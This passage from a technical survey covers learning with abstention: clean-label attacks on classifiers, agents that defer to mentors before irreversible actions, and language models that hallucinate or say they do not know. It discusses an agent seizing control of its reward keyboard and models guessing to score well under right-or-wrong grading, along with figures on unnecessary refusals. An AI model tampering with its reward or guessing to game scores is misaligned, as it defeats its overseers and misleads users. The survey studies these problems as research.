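Blanchard and colleagues lower the balanced rate to order √(dT) and prove that no method can improve on this order. For d = 10 and a million rounds, this gives about 3,200 mistakes and as many wrong abstentions, ignoring constants. With constants included and β = √(d/T), their explicit limit on mistakes is about 21,500. The designer can also reduce one type of error by allowing more of the other. Again ignoring constants, allowing only 100 mistakes would raise the limit on wrong abstentions to 100,000, a tenth of the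 stream.

The adversary could distort an estimate of ρₖ from past inputs by injecting many copies of one input. The algorithm instead counts the sets of past examples that the rules could still label in any way while fitting all the other examples. Copies do not add to this count, because each copy fixes the label of the others.

The proof then relies on the fact that the ordinary inputs could have arrived in any order. The learner would abstain on only a few of them, so the latest is unlikely to be one of those. This argument fails if the adversary reacts to earlier inputs, because a different order would have led to different injections. For linear boundaries with p features, Blanchard and colleagues' limits against such an adversary include a term of order p⁵ (ln T)⁵. With two features and a million rounds, this term is about 16 million before constants, so the limit is useless at that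 length. For lines in a plane, Edelman and Goel's method has a combined error of order T^(2/3), which is about 10,000 over a million rounds, before constants and logarithmic factors.

### Correct labels and free refusals

The adversary in these models may choose any input but cannot change a label. This is realistic in an example from Blanchard and colleagues, where a processor guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it before the condition has been evaluated. Evaluating the condition then gives the correct label, and a wrong guess only wastes some computation. Medical labels are less reliable. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), a thesis, addresses noisy labels, but only for single cut-offs with random errors and a known distribution. It also corrects parts of Goel and colleagues' argument for unknown distributions.

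Labels may be missing after an abstention, for example because a patient went to another clinic. Blanchard and colleagues give a version for this case with nearly the same limits when the injections are fixed in advance.

The true rule must also be in the class and stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues mention filters for illegal images, where a new law could change the right answers. They also show that in PQ learning, if the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on the test distribution and its refusal rate on the training distribution will both be below √(η/8). When η is 1 per cent, this limit is 3.5 per cent.

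Several of the guarantees don't account for computing time. Blanchard and colleagues' potential requires the learner to work out which sets of inputs the remaining rules shatter, and their paper gives no fast way to do this for a general class.

The way refusals are counted also makes the results less useful in practice. If an adversary sends a clinic 900,000 strange cases, the learner may refer them all to doctors, and none of these referrals counts as an error. The guarantee protects ordinary patients from unnecessary referrals, but it doesn't limit the doctors' workload.

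## Agents that ask before an irreversible action

An agent, a program that acts on the world, may not get to try again after a mistake, whereas a processor that guesses the wrong branch of a program loses a little time and can guess again. An agent's actions also determine which situations it meets next, so one mistake can lead to a situation that none of its examples cover. And unlike a classifier, which can answer ⊥ without changing the photograph, an agent cannot always abstain by doing nothing. If a car's program stops steering on a motorway, the car keeps moving.

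*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty of irreversible actions with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, but the agent may miss the high reward if it ignores one. Most research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, or that someone regularly returns it to the start. In other work, the agent is told in advance which actions are safe. A third solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action on its behalf.

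Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor from the same position, let each follow its own path, and compare their total rewards. If they instead compared the agent with the best that anyone could do from its current position, an agent in Hell would score perfectly, because all actions there are equally bad.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with many world models, which are hypotheses about how observations and rewards depend on its actions. The agent ranks these models by their probability given its experience and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their combined probability to exceed a chosen number β. It values each plan at the lowest expected reward that any of the remaining models predicts, and prefers the plan with the highest value.

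Suppose three models, A, B and C, have probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 per cent. They predict rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 for a familiar plan and 0.9, 0.7 and 0 for a new one.

| β | Models kept | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 0.9 | new |
| 0.9 | A, B | 0.5 | 0.7 | new |
| 0.99 | A, B, C | 0.4 | 0 | familiar |

An agent that averaged over the models would value the new plan at about 0.79 and choose it, despite the 4 per cent chance that it is worthless.

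An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so it sometimes lets the mentor act. At each step it samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get in that world. If this exceeds the value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The agent also defers whenever every plan has a value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

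Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as an explosion in a particular laboratory. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of one special world model. This model agrees with the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

The proof relies on the fact that no observation can distinguish this special model from the true model before E happens. The special model's probability therefore stays in a fixed ratio to the true model's probability, and the latter is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always keeps the special model, so it assigns zero value to any plan that would immediately cause E. It then chooses another plan or defers to the mentor.

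E only has to be an event that a program could detect within the computing limits that define the agent's class of models. Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even recognize it when it happens. This result goes further than the conservative planning in MIRI's proposal, which had no such theorem.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is one in 10,000 and the designers accept a 1 per cent chance of causing E, β must be at least 0.999999. An event that takes a longer program to detect usually has a smaller w, so it requires a β even closer to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over, so that the true model gains probability. If that raised w a hundredfold, a β of 0.9999 would be enough.

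The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. A β high enough to rule out the first explosion may also rule out the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor brings it about. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which an agent always assumed the worst possible return, and this extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

A very pessimistic agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent certain given its observations, and think people often miss such patterns.

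Cohen and Hutter also hope that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. Suppose an operator types the reward at a keyboard. "Reward is the operator's satisfaction" and "reward is whatever number is typed" both fit the agent's experience, like the strawberry and the button in Arbital's example. An ordinary agent might take over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would judge this plan by the first, under which it would get little reward. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and do not claim to have settled the matter.

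All the performance results concern the limit of infinite time and don't bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor. The calculations are feasible only for very simple classes of models, and Cohen and Hutter leave empirical comparisons to later work.

### Acting only where the models agree

A simpler way to avoid disasters is to do only what a trusted person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, applies pessimism to models of a demonstrator instead of models of the world. The imitator keeps every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all the more probable ones. It sets its probability of taking each action to the lowest that any of these models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act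 instead.

For example, one model of a driver might predict braking with probability 0.7 and swerving with 0.3, while another predicts 0.4 and 0.6. The imitator brakes with probability 0.4, swerves with 0.3 and queries with the remaining 0.3. If both models predicted the same probabilities, it would never query, even if the driver's next action were very uncertain. If one model gave braking a probability of 1 and the other gave swerving a probability of 1, it would always query. The imitator therefore queries because of uncertainty about which policy the driver follows, not because of randomness in the driver's behaviour.

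As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If a careful driver has a one in a million chance of swerving into a wall, the imitator's chance of choosing to swerve is no higher. To make it likely that the true model is kept, α should be a few orders of magnitude below that model's prior probability, which the designers have to estimate because they don't know which model is true. If α is too high, the imitator may discard the true model and act on a false consensus. If it is too low, models with little support keep triggering queries.

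An imitator also inherits the demonstrator's limitations. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) seeks an agent that can use a cautious adviser's help to outperform the adviser. Her algorithm is based on posterior sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis about its environment according to its probability and acts as if it were true. A separate procedure decides when to delegate an action to the adviser. Kosoy proves a bound on regret, here the reward lost compared with an optimal policy, for environments that contain traps and never reset.

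According to Plaut and colleagues, the adviser in Kosoy's model must take only safe actions and have some chance of taking the best one, so an adviser who chose at random among the safe actions would be good enough. The agent can learn from its own rewards which of these actions is best. But Kosoy's analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, so with enough time the agent can ask about every state. A self-driving car can't do this, because it never meets exactly the same traffic twice, and it needs some way to apply the advice it gets to new situations.

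### Why asking for help is not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, considers how an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help when the possible situations are unlimited. The agent sees what the mentor would do only when it asks. It never observes how risky an action was, because in real life one sees whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the agent's, and the aim is for regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

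This is much stricter than the usual goal of reducing the average error to zero. If the extra risk in each of T steps is 1/√T, the average over a million steps is only one in a thousand, but an agent that takes this risk a million times has almost no chance of survival.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that no agent can meet this goal in general if the share of steps on which it asks for help must also approach zero. In their proof, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. They divide this range into many equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. An agent that learns which action is safe in one section learns nothing about the others. The wrong action has only a small risk, which is highest in the middle of a section and zero at its edges.

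For example, with a million steps and 30,000 sections, the wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 120,000 if the highest risk in each section is one in 60,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times must guess in at least 29,000 sections, so it chooses wrongly about 480,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2 per cent, although the mentor is never at risk. The result holds even if the agent knows all the situations in advance.

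The agent in this example can already generalize to some extent, because the danger changes only gradually from one situation to the next. But the mentor's policy can switch between actions in so many places that the agent can't learn it from a small share of the steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in ordinary online learning. For example, a class with finite VC dimension meets this assumption if the adversary cannot concentrate the situations too heavily in any small region.

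They call the assumption about similar situations local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then using the mentor's action from another situation x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Suppose a doctor has told the agent how to treat a patient with a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray. The same treatment should then be nearly as safe for a spot of 3.1 millimetres. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, a suitable measure of distance has to place the two cases far apart, which is hard to arrange without knowing where such jumps occur.

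### How the queries become rarer

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a familiarity check. The learner predicts what the mentor would do and improves its predictions by asking the mentor at random times. Before acting, the agent looks for a recorded situation within distance ε of the current one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If there is none, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it.

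The check limits the harm from each mistake, and the learner limits the number of mistakes. If L is 1, ε is 0.001 and the learner makes 50 mistakes, they add at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, to the total risk. Both parts are needed, because a learner that makes few mistakes could still make a fatal one, and an agent that only checked for similar situations could make a million small errors.

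A smaller ε makes each mistake safer but requires more recorded situations. If n features describe each situation, halving ε can multiply the number of records needed to cover the same region by 2ⁿ. In the 2025 sequel, Plaut and colleagues choose ε so that the share of steps with a query falls in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2)).

The table gives this share without the other factors in the bound, so the actual limits may be higher.

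| Features | Share of queries in a million steps | Steps needed to reduce the share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The upper bound on the agent's excess risk shrinks at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, so with ten features it is still too loose to be useful after a million steps. With one feature, the earlier paper's algorithm would query on about 10 per cent of a million steps, but its bound on excess risk falls faster.

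Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in an environment where actions have permanent effects. The agent never sees its rewards or risks, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The limit on excess risk therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition counts any departure from the states the mentor would have reached as a catastrophe. If the total probability of a departure is at most 3 per cent over a million steps, and the reward per step is at most 1, the agent loses at most about 30,000 in expected reward.

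Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can approach its mentor's performance and also become self-sufficient in an environment with irreversible actions, unlimited states and no resets. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, theirs has no way to surpass the mentor, because it learns only from the mentor's actions. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Part of it takes a lot of computation, and it starts without any examples, so the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space. Starting with a set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of queries.

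The algorithm also needs exact distances, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Today's detectors are far from perfect, as the example of cats and dogs with overlapping features showed. If an agent represents a dangerous situation almost exactly like a safe one, it will not ask, and a single mistake can do far more harm than L × ε.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar et al., 2022) studied agents that learn to recognize irreversible states. On a suite of continuous control tasks, its algorithm needed less experience and fewer human interventions than existing methods. But "irreversible" in these tasks means that the agent cannot recover without help. For example, a robot arm may push an object off a table, and a person can put it back. The agent learns to avoid such states but asks for help when it does enter one, which would be too late to prevent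 injury if a patient had fallen instead of an object.

### Stopping when the surroundings change

An agent may also have to act outside the environment in which it was trained. A driving program trained on sensor data from one city, for example, may have to drive in another for which only dashcam footage is available. The footage shows where good drivers went but not how they steered. *Learning When to Stop*, by Goel and colleagues, extends Rejectron to programs that imitate an expert and uses such recordings as its unlabelled inputs.

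The learner chooses one policy to act and a small set of others as validators, all from the version space, which here is the set of policies that match the expert throughout the training runs. It picks validators that tend to disagree with the acting policy early in the recordings from the new environment. The agent continues only while every validator agrees with its next action.

A small set of validators is enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose someone draws K validators and one rival policy at random from the same distribution. Each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the acting policy, so the rival disagrees before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). With 19 validators, this is 5 per cent. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this to every rival that fits the training runs, including the expert's own policy.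 On most runs, the agent therefore stops before it departs from what the expert would have done.

The number of validators does not depend on the length of a run. If Rejectron were applied separately at each step, the number of training runs would grow with the square of the number of steps, so a hundred steps would require 10,000 times as many as one. Like Rejectron, the method does not limit how often the program refuses on new inputs, so a program trained in a sunny city may hand over control at every junction in a snowy one.

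Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version in LunarLander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing. They ran 20 trials, each with 30 labelled runs from a windless environment and 30 unlabelled runs from one with wind and a stronger initial push. Three validators determined when the program should hand over to the expert. With a suitable threshold for disagreement, the program almost never handed over in the windless environment but often did in the windy one, where this reduced the loss from its errors. The experiment was small, and the theoretical guarantee does not cover the heuristic that produced the validators.

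### What the mentor has to provide

These guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If a mentor has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each decision, a catastrophe is almost certain over a million decisions, and an agent that matches the mentor perfectly is no safer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

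A mentor who acts well may still be a poor supervisor. Cohen and Hutter point out that people might not recognize that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out themselves. This is a reason to let the mentor choose actions instead of approving the agent's plans. But even a good mentor has experience only with the situations that their own actions create. If a program hands over control in the middle of a skid that a careful driver would have avoided, the driver's usual competence may not help.

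Goel and colleagues define two measures of the harm in such cases. Stopped regret compares the agent with the expert only until the agent stops, so it excludes a later crash even if the crash was already unavoidable by then. Switched regret includes the harm over the whole run, with the expert taking over when the agent stops. A low switched regret means that the agent usually hands over while the expert can still prevent the damage, but it gives no such assurance if nobody takes over.

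The proofs also assume realizability. Cohen and Hutter can make this nearly certain by including every computable world model, but then the agent's calculations are impossible in practice. Plaut and colleagues' agent has to know a class that contains the mentor's policy, and the mentor must always choose the same action in the same situation, which rules out a doctor who decides differently when tired. Goel and colleagues allow for some error, but if the best policy in the class differs from the expert on a fraction Δ of runs, their bounds on stopping and regret include a term of order √Δ. When Δ is 1 per cent, this term is about 10 per cent, ignoring constants.

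These models also assume that the mentor answers at once. In practice, a surgeon supervising several robots may be busy, and a driver who has been reading needs several seconds to understand the road. The agent needs a default action while it waits, and its pessimism may not supply one. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero, because it then has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The imitator has the same difficulty, since it reserves part of its probability for asking a demonstrator who may not be there.

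Designers can specify a default themselves. Goel and colleagues imagine a car trained on dry roads that pulls over when it meets a blizzard. In some of the earlier research that Plaut and colleagues review, the agent also has a policy known to be safe, but it is periodically reset as well. Pulling over is safe only where there is room and other drivers can see the car. In a tunnel without a hard shoulder, stopping may be as dangerous as driving on. A car that relies on this default would have to ask for help before it enters the tunnel, while it can still wait for an answer.

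## Language models that say they do not know

Abstaining is easier for a chatbot than for a car, which needs a safe place to stop. Chatbots run on language models, networks that learn to predict text one word at a time, and these can produce "I don't know" as easily as any other sentence. But they often produce plausible falsehoods instead, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

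### Missing facts, missing answers and missing details

The question about Kalai's birthday has an answer that the model lacks. Other questions have no answer, because the matter is unsettled or the question assumes something false. Others leave out a detail that only the user can supply. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram of body weight and asks how much to give. The dose is 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 milligrams for a 30-kilogram dog, so the model should ask for the dog's weight.

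A web search may supply a missing fact, but it cannot settle an unanswerable question. The most helpful reply to such a question explains what is wrong with it. A clarifying question is worth the user's time only if the missing detail would change the answer. If the owner had asked which drug the prescription was for, the weight would not change the answer. The enumeration algorithm in KWIK learning applies the same test, querying only if its remaining rules give different answers.

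A model can also give the part of the answer that holds in every case, here "multiply the weight in kilograms by five". Kirichenko and colleagues count such partial answers as abstention, along with caveats and plain statements of ignorance. Refusing a harmful request is different, because the model may have the answer but withhold it as a matter of policy.

### Thresholds, repeated samples and probes

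Designers can apply a confidence threshold to a language model as they would to any classifier. They can ask the model to state its confidence, or use the probability that it assigns to its answer. This probability is easy to interpret in a multiple-choice test, where each option has one letter. In free text, an answer's probability is split among many phrasings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the probability of one phrasing does not show how likely the answer is to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

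*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, showing it up to 18 frames of each. When the model answered almost everything, 23.6 per cent of its answers were wrong. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold reduced this to 9.4 per cent, with 63.7 per cent of the questions answered. With only six frames, the median confidence stayed at 0.9, and Ortiz concludes that the model does not know when it lacks evidence. That seems too strong, because confidence did drop on some questions. At the same threshold, the share of questions answered fell to 53.7 per cent, and the error rate stayed at about 9 per cent. A third of the questions also concerned things that a single frame can show.

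Agreement among repeated samples is another sign of knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had a model answer each question twice, independently, and judge whether the two answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise. This works well when the model doesn't know a fact, because its guesses vary, and two random guesses at a birthday agree only once in 365 times.

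The check also withholds right answers. Suppose a model is right about a question 60 per cent of the time and its wrong answers are all different. It gives the right answer twice in 36 per cent of cases, so the check removes all the errors but also 40 per cent of the right answers. If the model has learned a common misconception, both samples may repeat it, and then the check does not remove the error. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the check reduced both errors and right answers in all four models that Kalai and colleagues tested: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

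A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and predicts, for example, whether the network's answer will be right. Kalai and colleagues review earlier research that found this activity carries information about accuracy. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It found that their internal activity reflects whether a problem is solvable, but that they often fail to abstain when it is not. A probe could use that information to block the answer. But it needs access to the network's internals, which most users of commercial models lack, and a probe trained on one kind of question may fail on another.

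### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. For three of the datasets, they took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. They tested 20 models and measured recall, the proportion of cases in which a model abstained when it should have.

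Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention was 24 per cent lower on average after reasoning training, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where such training improves accuracy. When part of a problem was missing, the models often invented it and then solved the problem. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Its written reasoning sometimes included doubts that its final answer left out.

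Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the cause is a reward for definite, correct answers. Comparing the versions of the Tülu 3 models released after each stage of training supports this. For most kinds of question, abstention improved while the model learned from sample answers and human preferences, then declined after a stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, abstention instead fell sharply as soon as the model trained on sample answers, perhaps because few samples showed anyone asking for a missing detail. A standing instruction describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without many more unnecessary abstentions.

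The finding about reasoning may not hold for every model. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini declined questions more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which do not reason at length. Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so a model may get better at declining questions when it lacks a fact but remain poor at declining problems that omit a necessary number. Small differences in AbstentionBench scores are also unreliable, because the program that identified abstentions agreed with human judgment on only 88 per cent of a sample.

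More recent models still have trouble judging what they know. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models trivia questions and asked them separately whether they knew each answer. The results show what would happen if each model answered only the questions it said it knew the answer to.

| Model | Error rate if it answers everything | Error rate if it answers only after a "yes" | Right answers withheld per 100 questions | Wrong answers withheld per 100 questions |
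|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 14.8% | 12.3% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.3% | 6.7% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8% | 4.4% | 14.6 | 3.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 would withhold more than four right answers for every error it avoided. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates for three later models on the AA-Omniscience test: 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 for Claude Opus 4.7. These rates cannot be shares of all questions, because the site also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent correctly. At most, they indicate which models guess more readily.

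### Why a model trained on true text still produces falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that this leads to errors even if the text contains none.

Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let |E| be the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The test data is half real text and half random falsehoods. If the classifier rejects a fraction *a* of the real text and accepts a fraction *m* of the falsehoods, its error rate is (*a* + *m*)/2.

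Each accepted falsehood has a probability above 1/|E|, and there are m|E| of them, so the model generates one of these at least a share m of the time. A calibrated model also generates statements below the threshold about as often as they occur in real text, which is a share a of the time. Few of these can be valid, because |V| statements with a probability of at most 1/|E| each add up to at most |V|/|E|. Together these give

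rate of generated falsehoods ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

The classifier can learn to spot spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

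A model can still avoid hallucinating despite this result. If it always answers "I don't know", it makes no false statements, though it is badly calibrated as an imitation of real text. Post-training, the second stage, can move a model partway toward this behavior. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match every computable truth, but a model that may abstain does not have to match them all. The paper also notes that post-training can itself introduce errors, because it rewards responses that people like, and people tend to like responses that agree with them.

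### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average. Guessing never lowers a model's expected score, and a model that guesses when unsure will rank above one with the same knowledge that abstains. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

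OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates this with the SimpleQA results of two of its models. The last three columns of the table show what each model would score per 100 questions with a penalty of zero, one or three points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | No penalty | One point | Three points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
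| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini beats the other model by two percentage points on accuracy alone, but it makes almost three times as many errors. A penalty of one twentieth of a point per error would put the other model ahead. If the penalty were one point, a model that declined every question would beat both.

The incentive is real but does not fully determine what companies build. OpenAI released the more cautious model even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy. The decline in abstention among the Tülu models is more direct evidence for the argument, because the right-or-wrong score was part of their training.

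### A penalty that sets the threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability p expects

p − (1 − p)L

from answering. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

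L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 article.) With a penalty of 3, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points at 80 per cent confidence and −0.2 at 70 per cent. The rule is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 − t for refusing. An examiner can create the same incentive by awarding t points for abstaining and none for errors.

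Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, and some hallucination tests do too. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores well when it is high and badly when it is low, and no imperfect model does best in both cases. If the penalty is stated, a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

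The 2026 article tested this with the check for agreement between two answers. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. With open rubrics and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points, it raised every model's score. At a penalty of 0, each model used its two samples to choose the better answer instead of abstaining. But stating the penalty was not enough to make the models cautious. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

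Most popular benchmarks still favoured guessing when the article appeared in April 2026. It mentions one recent exception, a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error and so rewards guessing only above 50 per cent confidence. SimpleQA counts declined questions separately, but people often quote only its accuracy figure. A single penalty treats all errors alike. Kalai and colleagues accept that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, but still defend stated thresholds as a practical compromise.

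### Training on "I don't know"

To train a model to abstain, a developer has to find out what that model knows, since one model may need to decline a question that another can answer. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama-2-7b-chat each trivia question ten times. If all ten answers were right, they used one of them as the training answer. Otherwise they used a statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

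After this training, the model declined most of the questions it could not answer, but also some that it could. The labels contribute to these unnecessary refusals, because a question counts as unknown even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten. Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses reduced the unnecessary refusals. At best, the model gave a right answer or a justified refusal on 79 per cent of the test questions.

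*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces this strict division with degrees of knowledge. It samples five answers to each question from Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, and gives the question a weight in training of

(1 + number of right answers) / 6.

If all five answers are wrong, the training text contains the right answer followed by an "I don't know" marker. The trained model then gives an answer first and flags it if it is doubtful, so the user can decide whether to read it anyway. This order worked better than putting the marker first or using it in place of the answer, probably because the model can better predict whether an answer is right once it has generated it.

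The last two columns of the table follow from the numbers the paper reports. The model was not trained on questions from RefuNQ or SelfAware.

| Question set | Answers right | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Unflagged answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | 30% | 11% | 56% | 46% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 19% | 22% | 51% | 27% |
| SciQ (science) | 63% | 4% | 22% | 67% |
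| RefuNQ | 22% | 20% | 55% | 33% |
| SelfAware | 31% | 17% | 54% | 44% |

The flags work about as well on the two new sets as on HaluEval, but many unflagged answers are still wrong, including nearly three quarters of those in medicine. R-Tuning, an older method, flagged 75 per cent of the correct answers in MedQA. It did hardly better than flagging answers at random, since about 83 per cent of its flagged answers were wrong, compared with 80 per cent of all its answers.

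Training with the marker also made the answers slightly worse. When the researchers kept the weights but removed the marker, average accuracy rose from 37.0 to 39.2 per cent in one small model and from 40.0 to 41.2 per cent in another.

Park and colleagues instead train a model to say accurately whether it knows an answer. They make many copies of the model with small random changes, ask each copy a trivia question, and separately ask whether it knows the answer. A copy earns 2 points for a right answer with a "yes", none for a wrong answer with a "yes", and 1 for any answer with a "no". They then shift the model towards the changes that scored best. If they rewarded only a match between the "yes" or "no" and whether the answer was right, a model could get full marks by answering everything wrongly and always saying "no".

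They measure the result with a quantity called d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of right answers with a "yes") − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers with a "yes"),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0. After training, Qwen2.5 3B said "yes" for about 71 per cent of its right answers and 31 per cent of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.02, up from 0.29. The three commercial models scored between 0.68 and 0.95.

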